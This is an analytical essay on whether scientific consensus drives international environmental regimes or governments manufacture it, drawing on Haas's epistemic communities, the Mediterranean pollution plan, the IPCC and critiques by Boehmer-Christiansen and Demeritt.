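# Does scientific consensus cause international regimes, or do regimes manufacture consensus?

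## What it means for consensus to cause a regime, or the reverse

Governments drew on a large body of research when they signed treaties on acid rain, ozone-depleting chemicals and climate change. In the usual account, scientists found each problem and came to agree about it, and governments then acted. Scholars of international politics have disputed that account since at least the 1990s. Governments paid for much of the research and in some cases set up the bodies that announced what scientists agreed on, so the treaties, or the wish for them, may have brought about the agreement. Whether agreement leads to treaties or the reverse matters for current efforts to build agreement about the risks of artificial intelligence through official bodies.

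### Consensus

Scientific consensus means agreement among most of the relevant experts on a factual claim, whether or not any official body has declared it. The date of an official report is a poor guide to when consensus formed, because a committee can announce an agreement that does not exist, and experts can agree for twenty years before anyone convenes them.

The philosopher Peter Vickers sets the bar for scientific consensus at 95 per cent agreement in a large, international and diverse scientific community, as Miller (2024) recounts in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. But his threshold is meant to identify claims that will never need revision, such as that the earth has an iron core, and governments have signed treaties on far weaker agreement. Vickers also wants scientists to ignore the figure, because if they aim for it they may reach it by pressuring dissenters, which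 would make it meaningless.

Researchers can measure agreement without convening a committee. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, set out to build an international network that could survey the world's scientists on an ongoing basis. Their questionnaire took about ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists answered it, a response rate of 33.9 per cent, according to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024). The results could be biased if those who did not answer hold different views.

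Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. He suggests asking whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Three things count in favour of that explanation: the researchers mean the same things by the same terms, several different methods appear to give the same answer, and the people who agree come from different backgrounds and employers. None of these depends on who organised the consensus, so someone could prove that governments organised it and still have no argument that its scientific claims are mistaken.

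### Regimes, and how they form

*Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of an international regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the parties' expectations converge in some area. More plainly, a regime is the rules, treaties and organisations through which states jointly govern an issue.

Regimes often take two decades or more to build. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, divide the process into three stages. During agenda formation, an issue comes to governments' attention, somebody frames it, and it becomes a priority. Institutional choice is the bargaining that follows, until the parties agree on the provisions. Operationalisation puts the agreement into practice, for example by making power-plant managers comply with it.

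In environmental law, states usually make institutional choices in two stages. They first sign a framework convention with general duties and procedures, and later add protocols with specific limits. In *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, Bodansky and Diringer (2010) explain that states accept precise obligations later, as uncertainty shrinks and political will grows. Political will here means the willingness of governments with enough influence to accept the burdens of joint rules.

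Causes can therefore run in different directions at different stages. European and North American states signed their acid rain treaty, the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP), in 1979, when they agreed on little about how severe the problem was. But they agreed to monitor and do research, and in Bodansky and Diringer's account that work helped to convince states of the need for detailed protocols. If so, the regime helped to produce agreement after the convention, and that agreement then helped to produce the limits in the protocols. Whether consensus or the regime seems to come first depends on the year from which one starts counting.

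"Cause" can also mean several things. Levy and colleagues argue that a theory of regime formation should explain whether a regime forms, how long it takes, and what it contains. Scientific agreement might have no effect on whether a treaty forms but still bring it forward by ten years or determine which pollutant it covers. It also works alongside power and interests, and the three are hard to separate. New knowledge can lead to technologies that shift bargaining power, and a powerful state can often secure better knowledge than its rivals.

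### Four things "manufacturing consensus" can mean

People who say that governments manufactured a consensus may have any of the following in mind:

1. Paying for research. A government funds the monitoring stations, the computer models and the salaries.
2. Convening experts to state what they agree on. The usual vehicle is a scientific assessment, an organised review of existing research meant to inform decisions.
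3. Choosing the questions and the framing. The sponsor settles what researchers study, what they measure and how the resulting report describes the problem.
4. Altering the conclusions. The sponsor changes what the experts report, so that the published text no longer matches what they found.

Only altering the conclusions directly undermines the evidence. A finding is evidence because it depends on what the researchers observed, so they would have reported something different had the world been different. A sponsor breaks that link by rewriting the finding, but not merely by paying for the research.

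Convening experts also leaves the underlying studies unchanged, though it can exaggerate how far people agree. Miller describes cases in which a panel hid its disagreements to protect its members' reputation and public trust in science. Groupthink can have the same effect. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government and its official scientific advisers shared the view that a lockdown would not work. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that the government and its advisers had been so close that they were less open to what other countries were doing. A false show of unity is harmful, but anyone can check for it by surveying experts who were not on the panel.

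Choosing which questions get studied is the awkward case, because a sponsor can mislead people this way with true findings. The clearest examples come from companies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes research on a class of heart drugs. Some studies measured irregular heartbeats, which the drugs reduced, and others counted deaths, which the drugs substantially increased. Industry funded the studies of heartbeats. Tobacco companies supported a researcher who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, a sound finding that was useful for drawing attention away from cigarettes.

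The standard of proof can influence what research finds, just as the choice of question can. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compared studies that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had published or taken part in. Researchers judge a result partly by its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there were no real effect. In a Meta study of benefits to users' well-being, researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. The studies of possible harm to the 2020 American election corrected for the number of comparisons, which is good practice but makes effects harder to establish. One of them found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect,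 although the result would have counted as significant under the standard used for well-being.

Weatherall and colleagues also built a simulation in which selective reporting alone can mislead policy makers. Scientists compare an established option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better, although they do not know that. They run trials, share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist watches every scientist and passes on to the policy makers only the real results that favour the worse option. Under many settings, the policy makers become almost certain that the worse option is better, even though the scientists reach the correct conclusion.

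The propagandist in the simulation can mislead policy makers without anyone faking data, because small honest studies often point the wrong way. If the new option succeeds 55 per cent of the time, about a quarter of ten-trial studies will still record more failures than successes, and a propagandist who watches enough scientists will keep finding such studies. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

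That last result points to the difference between choosing questions and altering conclusions. If a sponsor has only chosen the questions, more evidence can fix the problem, for example by funding neglected studies, counting deaths and reading the whole literature. But reading more studies makes things worse if the sponsor has altered their conclusions. (Burying unwelcome results is in between, because each published study is honest but the published record as a whole is not.) Paying for research can become a way of choosing the questions when one sponsor pays for everything. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of studies, all supported by tobacco companies. There would be a good chance that the consensus was false. That risk is lower when different governments fund the same field, as long as their interests really are opposed.

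### Three tests of causal direction

Order in time is the easiest test to apply, since it needs only dates. It can rule out a cause, since an agreement that scientists reached in 1990 could not have caused a treaty that governments signed in 1985. It is much weaker evidence that one thing did cause another. Governments may commission science because they expect a treaty, and the science will then come before the treaty without being its cause. The test can also miss causes that work slowly. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, warn that the influence of science on environmental policy may be indirect and take a long time to show, so a report that had no visible effect within five years may still have mattered.

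The counterfactual is what would have happened without a suspected cause. Clark and colleagues started from this idea when they defined an influential assessment as one that leads governments to adopt different policies from those they would have adopted otherwise. Although this is the right question to ask, nobody can observe the answer. Historians can compare similar issues, one with a consensus and one without, but the issues will also differ in cost, urgency and who gains.

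An outcome may have several causes, each sufficient, so even if a regime would have formed without a consensus, the consensus may still have helped cause it. Weatherall and colleagues raise this problem about tobacco, where regulation might have come slowly even without a campaign to cast doubt on the science, because smoking was part of the culture and the companies gave money to politicians. Levy and colleagues likewise find that regimes can reach the same end by several routes. They recommend process tracing, which reconstructs a case step by step to see how one event led to the next. Weatherall and colleagues instead used a simulation, because they could remove the propagandist and run it again, but they concede that a model alone cannot establish what happened in the tobacco case.

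The remaining test is whether the content of the findings follows the sponsor's interests. For companies, there is fairly strong evidence that it does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite reviews showing that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that studies funded by drug companies reported that treatments worked better.

A finding that suits its sponsor is not proof that the sponsor distorted it. Tobacco companies benefited from the finding that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the finding is true. A sponsor may back a line of research because it expects a certain answer, and that answer may be right. If a finding hurts the sponsor, the sponsor probably did not rewrite it, but may still have steered researchers away from something worse. A government's interest is also hard to identify, because its environment and energy ministries may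 want opposite results. A critic who chooses between them after seeing the finding can always match it to somebody's wishes. Comparing findings with interests is a fair test only if the critic establishes the sponsor's interest beforehand, from other evidence.

### One timeline, two directions

In a hypothetical case, two countries share a lake where algae have begun to kill the fish. In year 1 the two governments fund a research programme. In year 3 they convene thirty scientists, who report that fertiliser washing off farmland is feeding the algae. The governments sign a framework convention in year 5 and a protocol in year 8, which cuts fertiliser use by 30 per cent.

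Perhaps the ministers first blamed the sewage works, the scientists changed the ministers' minds, and the ministers took on a quarrel with farmers that they would otherwise have avoided. Or perhaps both finance ministries had already decided that fertiliser subsidies cost too much, and they ordered the research because the treaty was coming and they wanted a reason that farmers would accept. The dates are the same in both versions, so they can't show which is true. The report's content can't either, because fertiliser may be feeding the algae in both.

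A record of the governments' position before the panel reported would distinguish the two explanations. If the cabinet papers from year 2 already contain a draft with the 30 per cent cut, the report did not cause the cut, though it may have helped the governments win support for it. If those papers are all about sewage and the plan changes in year 4, the report is a much more plausible cause.

A historian would want a survey of lake researchers from before year 1 to find out whether the governments had created the agreement among the scientists, because the cabinet papers would not show this. If nine in ten researchers already blamed fertiliser, the governments paid only to announce an existing consensus, and the ministers may have got the idea, including the draft cut, from the scientists. If four in ten did, and the share rose as the monitoring data came in, public money produced the consensus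 by producing evidence. To find out whether anyone had altered the conclusions, the historian would need to compare the panel's own draft with the published text. Whichever history is true, a chemist would need to test the water to find out whether fertiliser feeds the algae.

Scholars of real treaties have taken three broad positions. Peter Haas and his followers hold that networks of experts with shared causal beliefs and a shared policy aim, which Haas calls epistemic communities, lead uncertain governments to act. Hughes traces the history of this view in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*. Others hold that governments decide what they want and then create, fund or take over expert bodies that can supply the agreement they need. Scholars of science and technology such as Sheila Jasanoff argue that scientific knowledge and political institutions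 shape each other as both develop, a process they call co-production.

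## The view that expert agreement leads governments to act

The political scientist Peter Haas doubted that governments know what their interests are, as theories that explain treaties by power and interest usually assume they do. An official who doesn't know what a chemical does to the atmosphere can't tell whether banning it would help or hurt the country, and has to ask somebody. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection of case studies, Haas (1992) argued that the people who answer such questions can change what governments want, and that these people's influence does not simply follow military or economic strength.

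In Haas's full definition, the members of an epistemic community have four things in common:

1. Principled beliefs. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and so on which policies would change it.
3. Notions of validity. They weigh and check evidence by the same criteria, which are the group's own.
4. A policy enterprise. They work on the same set of practical problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

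A group must meet all four criteria to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole share training but not values, so they are only a profession, though Keynesians might qualify. Interest groups share values but not a body of knowledge. Haas also distinguishes experts from lobbyists by arguing that experts would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while lobbyists would continue. That claim should be checked against historical cases, since experts also have careers and reputations to protect.

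An epistemic community is also much smaller than the group of experts who share a scientific consensus. Haas writes that the communities in the collection had relatively few members. A few dozen people could meet all four conditions even if most of their colleagues disagreed with them. So when followers of Haas say that expert agreement led a government to act, they may mean agreement within such a network, which most of the relevant experts may or may not have shared.

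### From uncertainty to policy

In Haas's account, the process starts when governments are uncertain about how the physical world works. Politicians are used to guessing whether a rival will cheat on a deal, but to learn how a gas behaves ten miles up, they have to find specialists. Officials don't always notice that they need this help. It often takes a crisis to break their habits, though experts can create one themselves by publishing something alarming. Haas argues that a crisis also weakens the forces that normally drive policy, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power.

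The experts then explain what causes the problem, how it connects with other problems, and who would win or lose from each response. Officials may work out the national interest from this explanation, or the experts may tell them what it is. The experts also narrow politicians' choices by pointing out which options would fail. A government that accepts their account may then influence others, so that several states come to want similar things.

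In Haas's account, experts keep their influence after a crisis passes because they don't only give advice but also take posts in advisory committees, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations. The number of such posts grew. Around 1950, 70 independent countries had some 850 ministries between them, and by 1975, 140 countries had 2,500. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Once experts hold these posts, cooperation can continue even after the states that first pushed for it have lost the power to compel it.

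Haas acknowledges that some officials ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, to delay acting, or to have someone to blame if things go wrong. He replies that experts consulted for these reasons may still steer a government toward goals it did not start with. He also accepts that power limits experts' influence. In one of the case studies, John Ikenberry examined the British and American economists who worked on the economic settlement after the Second World War, and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights.

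### The Mediterranean

Haas had already developed much of this argument by studying the Mediterranean, where coastal states adopted an action plan against pollution in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme. In 1976 they signed the Barcelona Convention, a framework treaty with protocols on dumping from ships and aircraft and on oil emergencies. In 1980 they added a protocol on pollution from land, a much bigger step because it required them to regulate their own factories and sewage.

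The experts were ecologists and marine scientists, some in the UN programme and some in national governments. Other natural scientists allied with them without sharing all their beliefs. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, argued that members of this community redirected their governments toward new objectives and, by working together across borders, brought national policies closer together. For example, Algeria and Egypt had been wary of environmental controls that might slow their industry, but came to support the plan as ecologists gained influence in their administrations.

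If power explained the Mediterranean plan, the plan would have followed the wishes of France, the leading state in the region, and weakened as France's lead shrank. Instead, its rules became broader. Interests alone explain somewhat more, since every coastal state had some reason to want a clean sea. But that reason existed from the start, so it doesn't explain why industrializing countries changed their minds about how much it mattered. Haas attributes that change to the ecologists.

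This argument does not rule out reverse causation. A government that was already warming to pollution control would also be more likely to hire ecologists, so the hiring could be a result of the change rather than its cause. Ruling this out would require showing that the ecologists arrived for some unrelated reason, or that ministers were still hostile to pollution control when they arrived.

The Mediterranean is also an odd case to cite as proof that consensus creates regimes, because in Haas's own account the regime came first. States set up the plan, the plan empowered the experts, and the experts then pushed governments to comply with it. In *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, a look back on decades of research, Haas counted this among the transformative effects of regimes, which bring new groups with their own causal beliefs into politics. The case is better evidence that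 experts can move governments from general duties to specific limits once a regime exists.

### Predictions

If Haas is right, experts should have the most influence when an issue is new and officials have no fixed views, or just after a shock. Policy should change after the experts gain access to officials, and the new policy should outlast the crisis, until a later failure discredits the experts. In the hypothetical polluted lake case, the ministers would keep blaming the sewage works until the panel reports.

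A government with members of the community in official posts should also adopt their policies sooner and more fully than one without them, even if the two countries are equally rich and polluted. This prediction is demanding because both governments have access to the same research. Haas points out that states have often reacted differently to the same expert evidence, so it is unclear how much agreement explains by itself. In his theory, the people who agree must also gain bureaucratic power and use it.

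On this view, politics should decide the issue when experts split into rival camps. Haas observes that governments in such cases have tended to decide more on political than on technical merits. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, a handbook chapter on the theory, gives an example from her research on growth hormones for livestock. Expert groups in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side could cite its own experts to justify its policy.

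Expert agreement can also lead governments away from a treaty. When governments tried to negotiate international arrangements for trade in commodities, a consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. Haas concludes that expert influence leads to coordination only if the experts' causal beliefs show a need for it. The episode somewhat supports his view, because if governments could always obtain the expert agreement they wanted, those seeking a deal would not have ended up with experts who thought it pointless. However, other governments may have found the experts' conclusion convenient.

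### Showing influence

Haas proposes a "straightforward but painstaking" procedure for establishing that experts influenced a government. The researcher first works out who belonged to the community, for instance by looking for names that recur on the lists of national delegations, or for the people who drafted background reports and briefed diplomats. The researcher then uses early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews to find out what the members believed. In fields that rely on models, it may be enough to check whether the members' equations have the same key variables.

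The researcher then traces what the members did and when officials changed their minds, and identifies credible alternatives that the members' influence ruled out. These alternatives serve as the counterfactual. The researcher must also ask whether power or interests could explain the same decision. Finally, Haas wants the researcher to compare countries and organisations where the community was active with those where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity.

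Early publications can also substitute for the survey that the historian of the polluted lake would have wanted. A scientist who wrote in 1965 that rivers were polluting a sea cannot have got the idea from a treaty secretariat that opened in 1976.

### Keeping science apart from policy

In later work Haas turned the theory into advice about how to organise science. He argued that science is likely to have more influence the more independent it is of policy, so experts should reach agreement among themselves, away from political pressure, and discuss its consequences with governments and the public afterwards. On this view, officials will trust a finding more if they don't suspect that another government bargained for it.

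This fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. Members of an epistemic community share a policy aim from the outset and seek government posts, and in the Mediterranean they owed much of their standing to an intergovernmental programme. Haas can reply that the order matters, because they agree before they take office. But experts may adjust their position to politics long before then. Dunlop warns that researchers who begin studying a group only once a consensus exists may miss earlier episodes, such as the group refining its position to gain access to decision-makers. Those researchers would see the agreement as insulated from politics.

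### Where the agreement comes from

Dunlop's warning bears on the main objection to the theory, which is that Haas starts with experts who already agree and takes for granted how their knowledge was produced. If funders, training or hopes of access led the experts to agree, the process that led governments to act may have begun elsewhere, possibly in a ministry, and the experts may have been only its last step.

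Haas anticipated this objection in 1992, accepting that funding agencies and career prospects influence what scientists study and that experts bring prior assumptions to what they observe. But he denied that all experts face the same pressures or that the effects are permanent. He gave the example of a company's atmospheric scientists, who stuck to their scientific beliefs against the company's immediate economic needs. He thought rival groups could reduce the distortions over time by testing each other's claims. He also suggested using a discipline's intellectual history to find out how far its beliefs reflect social conditions, so the objection can be investigated case by case.

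In a related criticism, the political scientist David Toke argued in 1999 that Haas gives experts too much influence at the expense of environmental groups and treats their knowledge as the truth about the world. Dunlop's reply the following year, *Epistemic Communities*, disputes this. She argues that, for Haas, a consensus is what a community accepts for now, by its own tests, and later work may overturn it. She traces this view to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists judge theories within a shared framework. She notes that in Haas's study of the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, the experts united behind a still unconfirmed hypothesis.

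Haas answers the charge of naivety by saying outright that his concern is the political influence of experts, not whether their advice is correct. But this doesn't settle whether expert agreement causes governments to act, and it arguably makes that question harder. If agreement is the product of a community with a history, then whoever shaped that history may have caused both the agreement and the policy. In Haas's favour, that claim still needs evidence, and proof of funding is not enough.

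Dunlop conceded more on politics, agreeing with Toke that Haas has no convincing account of how experts deal with other groups. She cited Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations and complained that the approach neglects how scientific information can rationalise existing conflicts. She also took up the argument of James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, that experts who agree with one another are only a "natural coalition" and must bargain with other groups to turn it into a winning one. On that view, a consensus may be necessary for a treaty but explain little about its timing, which depends on the experts' allies.

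Haas conceded more in a later exchange with Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, who had argued that science can be embedded in politics and still be legitimate. He agreed entirely, and wrote that expert consensus is always partial and temporary and may depend partly on factors outside science. Littoz-Monnet and others hoped that openness about how scientists reach agreement would increase trust in them, but Haas thought it might reduce trust when politics is already hostile. His concern is about what to tell the public and does not answer the objection.

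### Few tests

Investigating each case would do much to settle these disputes, but researchers mostly haven't done it. Dunlop counted 638 works that cited Haas's essay by 2011 and found that few identified a community by its four features. Most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who give policy advice. Cross (2013) reviewed the field in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* and reported that most studies looked at a single case, usually one involving scientists, and that the idea had hardly developed since 1992.

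The shortage of comparisons is a serious weakness because Haas himself proposed comparison as the answer to the problem of correlation. The choice of cases can also favour the theory. Cross describes a study of environmental experts in the European Union by Anthony Zito, a sceptic who deliberately chose an easy test. He concluded that the experts were more likely to have influence early in policy-making, before the costs of change were known. This agrees with Haas on timing, but a success under favourable conditions is weak evidence about hard cases.

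Cross proposes that researchers measure how cohesive an epistemic community is instead of asking whether one exists. She would look at how members are chosen and trained, how often they meet and how good those meetings are, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. She hypothesizes that more cohesive groups are better at persuading governments, partly because people who know and trust each other can overcome disagreements about substance. If she is right, a government could make experts more persuasive by having them meet regularly, even without new evidence.

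She also notes that governments sometimes bring the experts together. In one of the 1992 case studies, Emanuel Adler credits the ideas of American arms control specialists with helping to produce the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The US government had initially selected that group. Cross thinks this matters little, because a group becomes an epistemic community through what its members do once they have met. One could test that by comparing, on a single issue, experts whom governments convened with experts who found each other on their own.

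## The view that governments create the agreement they need

In Haas's theory, governments turn to experts because they don't know what they want. Other scholars think governments usually do know. On their view, a government first decides how far it will go for reasons of cost, energy policy or diplomacy, and then builds expert agreement to support that decision by funding research, choosing advisers and publicising the findings that fit.

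The political scientist Eugene Skolnikoff, in *From Science to Policy*, took a version of this view of American climate policy. He granted that scientists' warnings had put climate change on the political agenda, but held that political and economic forces determined what the government did about it. In his account, politicians cited the science only to support positions they had reached on other grounds. This is a claim about how governments use expert agreement, and it would hold even if scientists had reached that agreement by themselves. The claim that governments also help produce the agreement is stronger and needs separate evidence.

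The geographer David Demeritt, in *The Construction of Global Warming and the Politics of Science* (2001), describes a case he witnessed while working at Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service. The Canadian cabinet was divided before the 1997 negotiations in Kyoto, where industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. A senior adviser who wanted ministers to support cuts asked Demeritt's group for figures on the "costs of inaction", with enough local detail for ministers to recognise their own constituencies. The group doubted that anyone could answer the question meaningfully. But its members shared her aim, and their boss told them that cooperating would help them in the next round of budget cuts. Senior researchers told them that their doubts were political and had no place in a scientific assessment. The group reported estimates that economists had already published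 and tried to explain their flaws. The numbers were later repeated uncritically in plans for another national study.

In this account, the adviser had a conclusion and commissioned evidence to support it. Nobody falsified anything, but most of the researchers' misgivings did not reach the reader. The account comes from only one participant and concerns one report.

### Wanting a treaty and wanting delay

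The Canadian adviser wanted action, but an official who wants to avoid action may order much the same study.

A government that wants a treaty and one that doesn't can both have reasons to support the same international scientific panel. Suppose a minister wants a treaty, but her finance ministry objects to the cost and other governments suspect that her proposal favours her own country's industry. A report by her own scientists will persuade neither, so she proposes an international panel with members from the doubting countries. Another minister wants no treaty but faces an alarmed public. He can't say he doesn't care, so he says the science is unsettled and a panel should settle it. He wants the panel to be international and official so that he has a say in who sits on it and a reason to resist other proposals until it reports.

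Compagnon and Cramer (2016), in *The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES*, find both motives among the American officials who supported the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. With the panel in place, governments dispute its interpretation of the science in ways that would strengthen their position in climate negotiations, according to *The global politics of scientific consensus*.

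A minister may also simply want to know the answer, as Haas assumes. Unlike the other two, that minister would change course if the panel reported something unexpected. But historians only see how ministers reacted to the report the panel actually wrote, so they have to infer motives from indirect signs.

A panel's instructions can suggest whether a minister wants a treaty or a delay. A minister who wants a treaty will probably time the report for a negotiation, ask about the damage, and accept evidence that is good enough to act on. One who wants delay is more likely to leave the date open, ask what remains uncertain, and set a very high standard of proof. The best evidence comes after the panel reports. If a minister said beforehand what finding would be enough, received it, and then asked for another study, the request for science was probably a way to stall.

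Often, though, the record leaves the motive unclear. In *Modelling and the nation*, Martin Mahony and Mike Hulme used newly released archives and interviews to reconstruct the negotiations behind Britain's national climate modelling institute, the Hadley Centre, which opened in 1990. They found that scientific ambition helped shape the institute, but so did the Conservative government's preference for "sound science" and high standards of evidence in environmental policy. A government might hold that preference because it wants to get the answer right or because it wants to delay an answer.

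Delay can also backfire, because a minister who orders a study to gain five years may face better evidence and better-informed voters when it is done. Compagnon and Cramer argue that governments carefully limited the role of science in climate negotiations to keep the decisions for themselves. But governments couldn't stop the IPCC's reports from reaching the press and the public, who then put some pressure on them.

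### Boehmer-Christiansen's argument

Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, a geographer at the University of Hull, made the politics-first case for climate in a two-part article in 1994. She started with the researchers who ran the big international programmes. They wanted money to build computer models of the planet and develop alternative energy sources, and public concern about the climate gave governments a reason to fund them. But she argued that these researchers had less to gain from a solution, because governments need much less advice about a problem once regulation or new technology has dealt with it. Research bodies therefore tend to give ambiguous advice, describing the problem as serious enough to deserve attention but uncertain enough to need more study.

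Ambiguous advice is useful to politicians too. A government that already wants to close coal mines or build nuclear power stations can quote the warnings, and one that exports coal can quote the doubts. In Boehmer-Christiansen's account, governments took up the advice where it suited their existing energy policies. When an independent group of scientific advisers gave advice with awkward consequences for energy policy, the IPCC replaced the group. The 1992 UN climate convention then committed governments to a lot of research and reflected uncertainty more than precaution. In *Political Pressure in the Formation of Scientific Consensus* (1996), she wrote that science would remain "a servant of politics" and that interests ranging from energy producers to international bureaucracies had all found appeals to science useful.

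In her account, researchers and politicians each pursued their own interests, which happened to fit, so governments did not simply dictate a consensus. She doubted the science as well as the politics. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate scepticism, quotes her in its profile *Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen* as "agnostic" about whether humans are causing global warming. But her account of the politics could be right even if the warming is entirely human-made.

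### What it explains

The argument is strong where it concerns money. The oceanographer John Woods, in *IPCC and all that*, recalls that climate scientists had to learn to convince governments to pay billions of pounds for global experiments. Demeritt reports that more than two-thirds of the US federal climate research budget went to observing the earth, mostly from space. Citing Boehmer-Christiansen, he adds that without climate research, officials would have struggled to justify the satellites after the Cold War. When critics complained that the programme was of no use to policy, its managers shifted money toward forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world.

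It also explains timing fairly well. In the 1980s, the most elaborate climate models left out sulphate aerosols, fine particles from burning fossil fuels that reflect sunlight and cool the air. The models showed more warming than thermometers had recorded, and sceptics said this proved them wrong. In 1995, John Mitchell and colleagues at Britain's Meteorological Office added the particles, and the match with observed temperatures improved greatly. Demeritt cites a review by Curt Covey, who pointed out that the technique was simple enough for modellers to have tried years earlier. Covey also gave a more mundane reason for the delay, that referees could be harsher on a crude treatment of aerosols than on a paper that ignored them. Demeritt thinks the sceptics' criticism influenced when and how modellers did the work.

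The argument may be strongest on how science is received and used. Compagnon and Cramer show that the goal of limiting warming to 2°C was a political target, though many people believe the IPCC set it. European governments adopted it in 1996 and later pushed it in negotiations until the UN climate conference endorsed it in 2010. The IPCC's reports describe damage that is already significant at about 1°C and grows gradually from there, so they contain no natural stopping point. How much damage to accept is a question of values, and governments chose the target for their own reasons.

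### What it does not explain

The argument is much weaker at explaining the physical findings themselves. In the aerosol case, politics may explain why Mitchell's team ran the simulation in 1995, but it doesn't explain why the match improved. The team took its aerosol concentrations from independent data rather than inferring them from the temperature record, so the simulation could have failed.

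An interest in alarm also can't explain why scientists settled on warming rather than cooling. In *The Political Economy of Climate Change Science*, a briefing paper from the mid-1990s, the economist Roger Bate of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, noted that a World Meteorological Organization official had warned in 1975 that the world was cooling. He took this as a sign that UN agencies follow whatever theory will justify their work. But a coming ice age would have justified it as well as a warming planet, so something other than their budgets must have changed their minds, most likely the evidence.

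The basic physical claim is also older than government budgets for climate research. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by several degrees. His paper shows that a scientist could reach this conclusion without pressure from a climate ministry. It made little impression at the time, so it isn't evidence that scientists agreed before governments paid them.

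Even the claim about researchers' motives is open to dispute. *IPCC gazing and the interpretative social sciences* (Shackley and Skodvin, 1995) questions whether scientists joined the IPCC mainly to get research funds, and stresses how much of its work was negotiation between different groups. Some evidence supports this doubt. If scientists had mainly wanted to keep the problem open, they would have kept asking for more study. Yet at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, the emphasis shifted from the need for research to the need for political action, as Hughes recounts in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*. A follow-up workshop, which also included officials and campaigners, suggested cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 66 per cent. Boehmer-Christiansen could answer that bold proposals attract money too, but if the same motive can lead to both caution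 and boldness, it doesn't help much in predicting what scientists will recommend.

### How opponents of climate policy used it

Bate's paper is an early example of opponents of emission cuts using this argument. He relied on public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as pursuing their own interests, and cited Boehmer-Christiansen on the growth of environmental work in international bureaucracies. He argued that UN officials gain bigger budgets from evidence that action is needed, and that many climate scientists owed their careers to global warming. But he added that the IPCC's lead authors might well believe what they wrote. In the foreword, Julian Morris went further, claiming that Bate had shown how and why "sound science" had been crowded out of the debate. Bate's account of incentives couldn't show that, because it left open whether the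 science was sound.

Others made the same jump. After the IPCC concluded in 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hot Politics* claimed there was evidence that the assessment was "driven by politics, and not science". The physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Edwards and Schneider answered that charge in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, and Demeritt considers their rebuttal comprehensive. A later working paper from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, extended the suspicion to federally funded research in general, though it stated that it was making no specific allegations of bias.

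Demeritt calls Boehmer-Christiansen's version "relatively sophisticated" compared with these, but he faults arguments of this kind for focusing on what politicians do with finished science and ignoring the judgements researchers make when they choose methods and decide what counts as a good result. This criticism is only partly fair to Boehmer-Christiansen, who did write about how researchers set their agendas. But she explained those agendas mainly by the wish for funds, which does little to explain why a modeller trusts one technique over another.

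His other criticism is more damaging to the opponents. He borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between refuting a claim and unmasking it, which means showing which social arrangements helped to produce it. Seitz and his allies treated unmasking as refutation, as if any social influence on a finding proved it false. That only works if good science is free of social influence, and no science is. By that standard, the sceptics' own research, some of which oil companies paid for, would fail too.

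Supporters of climate policy had made this attack easier. In *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique* (2006), Demeritt criticised Lord May, the president of the Royal Society, for urging governments to agree on a "scientifically-determined target" for greenhouse gases. If politicians say a policy follows from the science, their opponents will attack the science, and often the scientists, instead of arguing about the policy. A leaked Republican strategy document advised candidates to do this.

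### Findings that sponsors did not want

Governments keep funding research that embarrasses them, which they would not do if they could buy the agreement they needed. In 2002, the US State Department published a climate report which accepted that recent warming was "likely due mostly to human activities". President George W. Bush, who had already withdrawn from the Kyoto agreement, dismissed it as "a report put out by the bureaucracy". His government was still funding much of the world's climate research.

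Bate would reply that the sponsor who matters is the agency, which gains from alarm whatever the president thinks. That is possible, but it is a narrower theory than the claim that governments decide their policy and then obtain the science to match. The narrower theory also has to explain why an agency would risk its budget by annoying the people who set it.

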